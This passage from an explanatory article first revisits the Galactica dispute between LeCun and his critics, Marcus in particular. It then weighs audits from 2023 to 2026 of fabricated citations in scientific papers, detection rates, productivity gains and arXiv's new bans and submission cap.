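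Black's point about the hype was sound, and he had cautioned against it in his original thread, but it was only one of his objections in 2022. He had also called Galactica "potentially distorting and dangerous for science" because of the text it would put into circulation, which more modest advertising wouldn't have changed. He probably would have objected even if LeCun had tweeted only about a predictive keyboard, though fewer people might have joined in.

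Booch played a smaller part. In 2022 he had called Galactica "little more than statistical nonsense at scale", as well as amusing, dangerous and unethical. Naik quotes no new argument from him in 2024. Booch later told Marcus that LeCun had been "consistently" tone deaf to the implications of his own work.

### Marcus and the charge of reversal

Marcus and LeCun once got on well, according to a third-person account that Marcus wrote soon after ChatGPT's release and that PicoBlog's *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* reproduces. They appeared together at public events, and LeCun described Marcus as his favorite critic. In 2017 they held a civil debate at NYU, moderated by the philosopher David Chalmers. Marcus opened it with a list of points on which they agreed, which LeCun had approved that day. They fell out in January 2018, when Marcus published a critique of deep learning and LeCun dismissed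 it as "mostly wrong". By Marcus's account, the fight over Galactica was worse than anything before it, with insults and brief talk of libel suits.

Marcus wrote that after ChatGPT succeeded, LeCun "began to channel Marcus", telling people about the limits of language models and of making them ever larger. Marcus said he wouldn't disagree with any of it.

Marcus repeated the accusation more bitterly after The Wall Street Journal profiled LeCun, who was about to launch his own company. He wrote that LeCun had accused him of a "rearguard action" when he criticized language models in 2019, and was still promoting Meta's as "amazing work" in November 2022. According to Marcus, LeCun fully changed his mind only "after Galactica tanked and ChatGPT ate his lunch", and then presented the criticisms as his own without crediting Marcus, Bender or others who had made them first.

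It would be natural for LeCun to think less of language models after his company had fallen behind in them, and the timing partly fits that explanation. Semafor dates his case against scaling them up to the beginning of the ChatGPT era. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that by June 2023 LeCun was predicting they would be a passing fad.

But LeCun had doubted language models before he had any such motive. In August 2022, three months before Galactica, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in the magazine Noema that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human understanding. His praise of Galactica doesn't contradict this, because a tool can be useful to a scientist without being a step toward human-level intelligence. In February 2023 he made both points on Twitter, saying that language models are useful as writing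 aids but don't reason or plan.

LeCun has kept to that position. At Davos in January 2025, in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session, he compared language models to driving assistance, as he had during the Galactica affair. He said they produce text that a user who knows the subject has to check and correct. That July, in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he denied having called language models a dead end in general, saying they were one only for someone trying to reach human-level AI.

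So the charge of a complete reversal fails, although LeCun did become much more vocal about the limits of language models once the leading one belonged to someone else. Marcus could have made the narrower criticism that LeCun promoted Galactica without publicly disputing the paper's claim that it could "reason about scientific knowledge", yet three months later was saying that such models don't reason at all.

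His later statements are more qualified. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems in which a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. LeCun accepts that these systems reason, through a primitive kind of search, but says they are "no longer pure LLMs".

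## What happened to scientific publishing, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026 there was enough data to check much of what the two sides had predicted. Black had predicted that false references would enter real papers, escape notice and damage science, while LeCun had predicted that language models would help scientists without hurting publishing. The claims about references are the easiest to test, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't.

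### Counting citations of papers that don't exist

In the largest test, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles, and from three preprint servers: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

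For each reference, a program extracted the title and searched for it in two large catalogs of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1 percent of them. Many of the rest weren't academic works or had titles the program had misread. The team used a small OpenAI model to discard the non-academic ones, then extracted the remaining titles again, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the work turned up there or several papers had cited the same title.

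A reference that still had no match could be real, since catalogs have gaps and authors have always made mistakes in titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. If, say, 1.0 percent of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4 percent had none in 2025, they would put non-existent citations at 0.4 percent. This method estimates how many citations are non-existent but doesn't identify which ones.

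| Collection | References checked | Estimated non-existent share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample of papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Small percentages add up because papers have long reference lists. The arXiv papers averaged about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39 percent means about one non-existent citation for every eight or nine papers. Zhao and colleagues extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 non-existent citations for 2025 across the four collections. Nearly two-thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, so most of these references were in papers that a journal had already accepted.

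Most of the false references came from many authors, not a few reckless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. This roughly matches Black's description of false references scattered through papers that otherwise look legitimate.

Black's worry that real researchers would get false credit also broadly came true. Names in citations of non-existent works were 22.2 percent less likely to match a known researcher than names in real citations. Those that did match belonged to researchers who had published 68.8 percent more papers than those in comparable real citations. The copying that Black predicted has started too. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite the works listed.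 Their matching rule accepts a title that several papers have cited, so it will count a false reference as genuine if enough papers copy it.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. LeCun claimed that August that publishing was unharmed, before most of the increase had happened. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which compile citations automatically. If so, connecting language models to the web hadn't solved the problem by 2025.

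### How far to trust the estimate

The method can't prove that a language model wrote any particular reference. The evidence for blaming language models is the timing and a moderate correlation (0.44) across arXiv's subfields between signs of AI-assisted writing and the rate of non-existent citations. If authors have begun to cite more real works that the catalogs don't cover, the method would count those as non-existent too. The method works less well for heavily mathematical papers and for fields that leave titles out of their references. The annual total is partly a projection because the data stop in August.

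Other errors push the estimate down. The program checked only titles, so a real title with made-up authors would normally count as genuine. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, includes such a case: a real title and venue credited to prominent scholars who hadn't written the paper. Its manual checks confirmed 30 false references in 14 papers. At the field's main conference, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, still a small number.

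A second large audit found a much lower rate of fabricated references. In May 2026 the medical journal The Lancet published a letter by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who had checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central one by one and found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, there were 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August works out to nearly 1,400 per 10,000, about 27 times as many.

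Most of this gap probably comes from which references each team could check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods and notes that Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed ID, the standard codes that identify a paper. An invented paper has no code of its own, so many invented references were presumably among the 28.5 million that the team left out. Both teams found a steep rise, but the Lancet figure is best read as a minimum and the other as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

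CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that, besides language models, Topaz's team listed deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as possible causes. Their automated system had a precision of 91 percent, so about one flag in eleven was wrong.

### Who caught them

LeCun had counted on trained readers to spot fakes, and Zhao and colleagues tested two of the filters that scientists run. Among 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, they found that the share of references that didn't exist had reached about 2.2 percent by August 2025, well above the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators don't audit reference lists, so they were probably reacting to other faults. The moderators still let through an estimated 78.8 percent of the non-existent citations submitted. The team also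 followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found that 85.3 percent of the non-existent citations remained in the published versions.

Specialists in language models did no better. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from three leading conferences on language technology and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to non-existent work. Half were from the most recent conference. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at another conference in 2026 found such references in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted.

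Black's prediction that false text would be hard to detect applies less to references, because anyone can expose a false one by looking it up. But it is hard to do this for thirty references in every paper. Badalova and Mayr tested five automatic checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had errors. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 correct ones. At that rate, a reviewer would have to investigate about fifteen false alarms in an ordinary arXiv paper. The test covered only three documents, however, and better catalogs could improve these tools quickly.

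Authors may catch false references better than moderators or reviewers do. In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9 and 91.4 percent of the references that language models produced were false. If large numbers of scientists had pasted such lists into their papers unread, the rates of false references in published papers would be far above 0.39 percent. Either most authors check their references, or they mostly find them some other way. This partly supports LeCun's picture of a scientist in charge of a writing aid. The people who failed to check tended to be newcomers. On arXiv, papers with false references had senior authors with 62.1 percent fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers.

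Journals have been slow to correct papers with false references. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team flagged were still uncorrected. In one, 18 of the 30 references were false.

arXiv has gone further and punishes authors. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, and CERN Courier (2026) lists citations of non-existent papers among the examples. A section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal, The Next Web reports. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The detection figures suggest they were right to doubt it.

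### What scientists gained

LeCun's claim that language models would help scientists is also well supported, at least for the amount of work they produce. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They identified each author's first abstract whose wording resembled a language model's, then compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors without such an abstract. Output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN. The increase was larger for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, up to 89.3 percent on bioRxiv, as one would expect if the models mainly make writing in English easier. Four of the six authors also worked on the audit by Zhao and colleagues, so the best evidence for each side comes largely from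 the same people.

The study doesn't show that language models caused the increase. Someone with several papers to finish has more reason to start using one, and the detection method misses authors who heavily edit a model's output.

The findings on quality are less encouraging. Among papers without signs of AI, those in more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among papers with such signs, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. LeCun could take some comfort from this, since reviewers weren't simply taken in by polished writing. But they had to read the papers to judge the work, and they can no longer use good prose as a rough sign of care.

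*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists, points to the same extra work. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the savings checking the AI's output, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. That still leaves a substantial net gain. But Google, which sells AI, led the research, and the hours are the scientists' own estimates. Hall also notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent users.

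OpenAI has a similar interest in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), its own study of 1,819 academic users. The study found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. That is close to the use LeCun had in mind for Galactica. The users asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests.

### arXiv's cap

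More papers from each author mean more work for whoever screens them. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024, roughly twice as many as eight years earlier. Monthly submissions nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. In arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called this a stopgap and explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers.

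Some of the growth is presumably good research done faster. But arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers, according to Gault (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small group of authors was sending in many low-quality papers, which could make other people's work wait days or weeks. This harms publishing, and neither side in the Galactica dispute had emphasized it much. Marcus came closest when he warned about text that could be easily produced in bulk, but he was thinking mainly of propaganda.

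Avasthi (2026) objected to arXiv's cap, arguing that it tied the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare, when a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi drafted the post with Anthropic's Claude, then argued with it and revised the text, much as LeCun had imagined scientists would.

Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). The total overstates the increase, because October is a day longer than September and the daily average rose by only about 1 percent. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. One month is too short to judge the cap.

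### Damage to science, and Galactica's share of it

None of this measures the health of science as a whole. The audits count a false reference in an introduction, which may not affect the paper's results, the same as one behind a medical recommendation, which could hurt someone. They don't count real papers cited for claims that aren't in them, which Zhao and colleagues believe is the more common error and much harder to detect. They also don't show how often a false reference misled anyone. As for the benefits, hours saved and papers written don't measure discoveries. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, as Hall notes, but drug discovery and experimental biology haven't sped up nearly as much.

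Galactica also probably would not have changed the totals much. The demo was offline throughout, so the false references in these audits came mostly from other models. By the time the steep rise began in 2024, a model from 2022 would have been badly out of date. The planned Overleaf co-pilot might have mattered more than the demo, because it would have put generated citations straight into scientists' drafts. If it had been only as accurate as Galactica was at launch, the problem could have started a year or more earlier. But it might have caught some of the errors that authors later pasted in from elsewhere if it had included the verification layer that Galactica's creators said any product would need.
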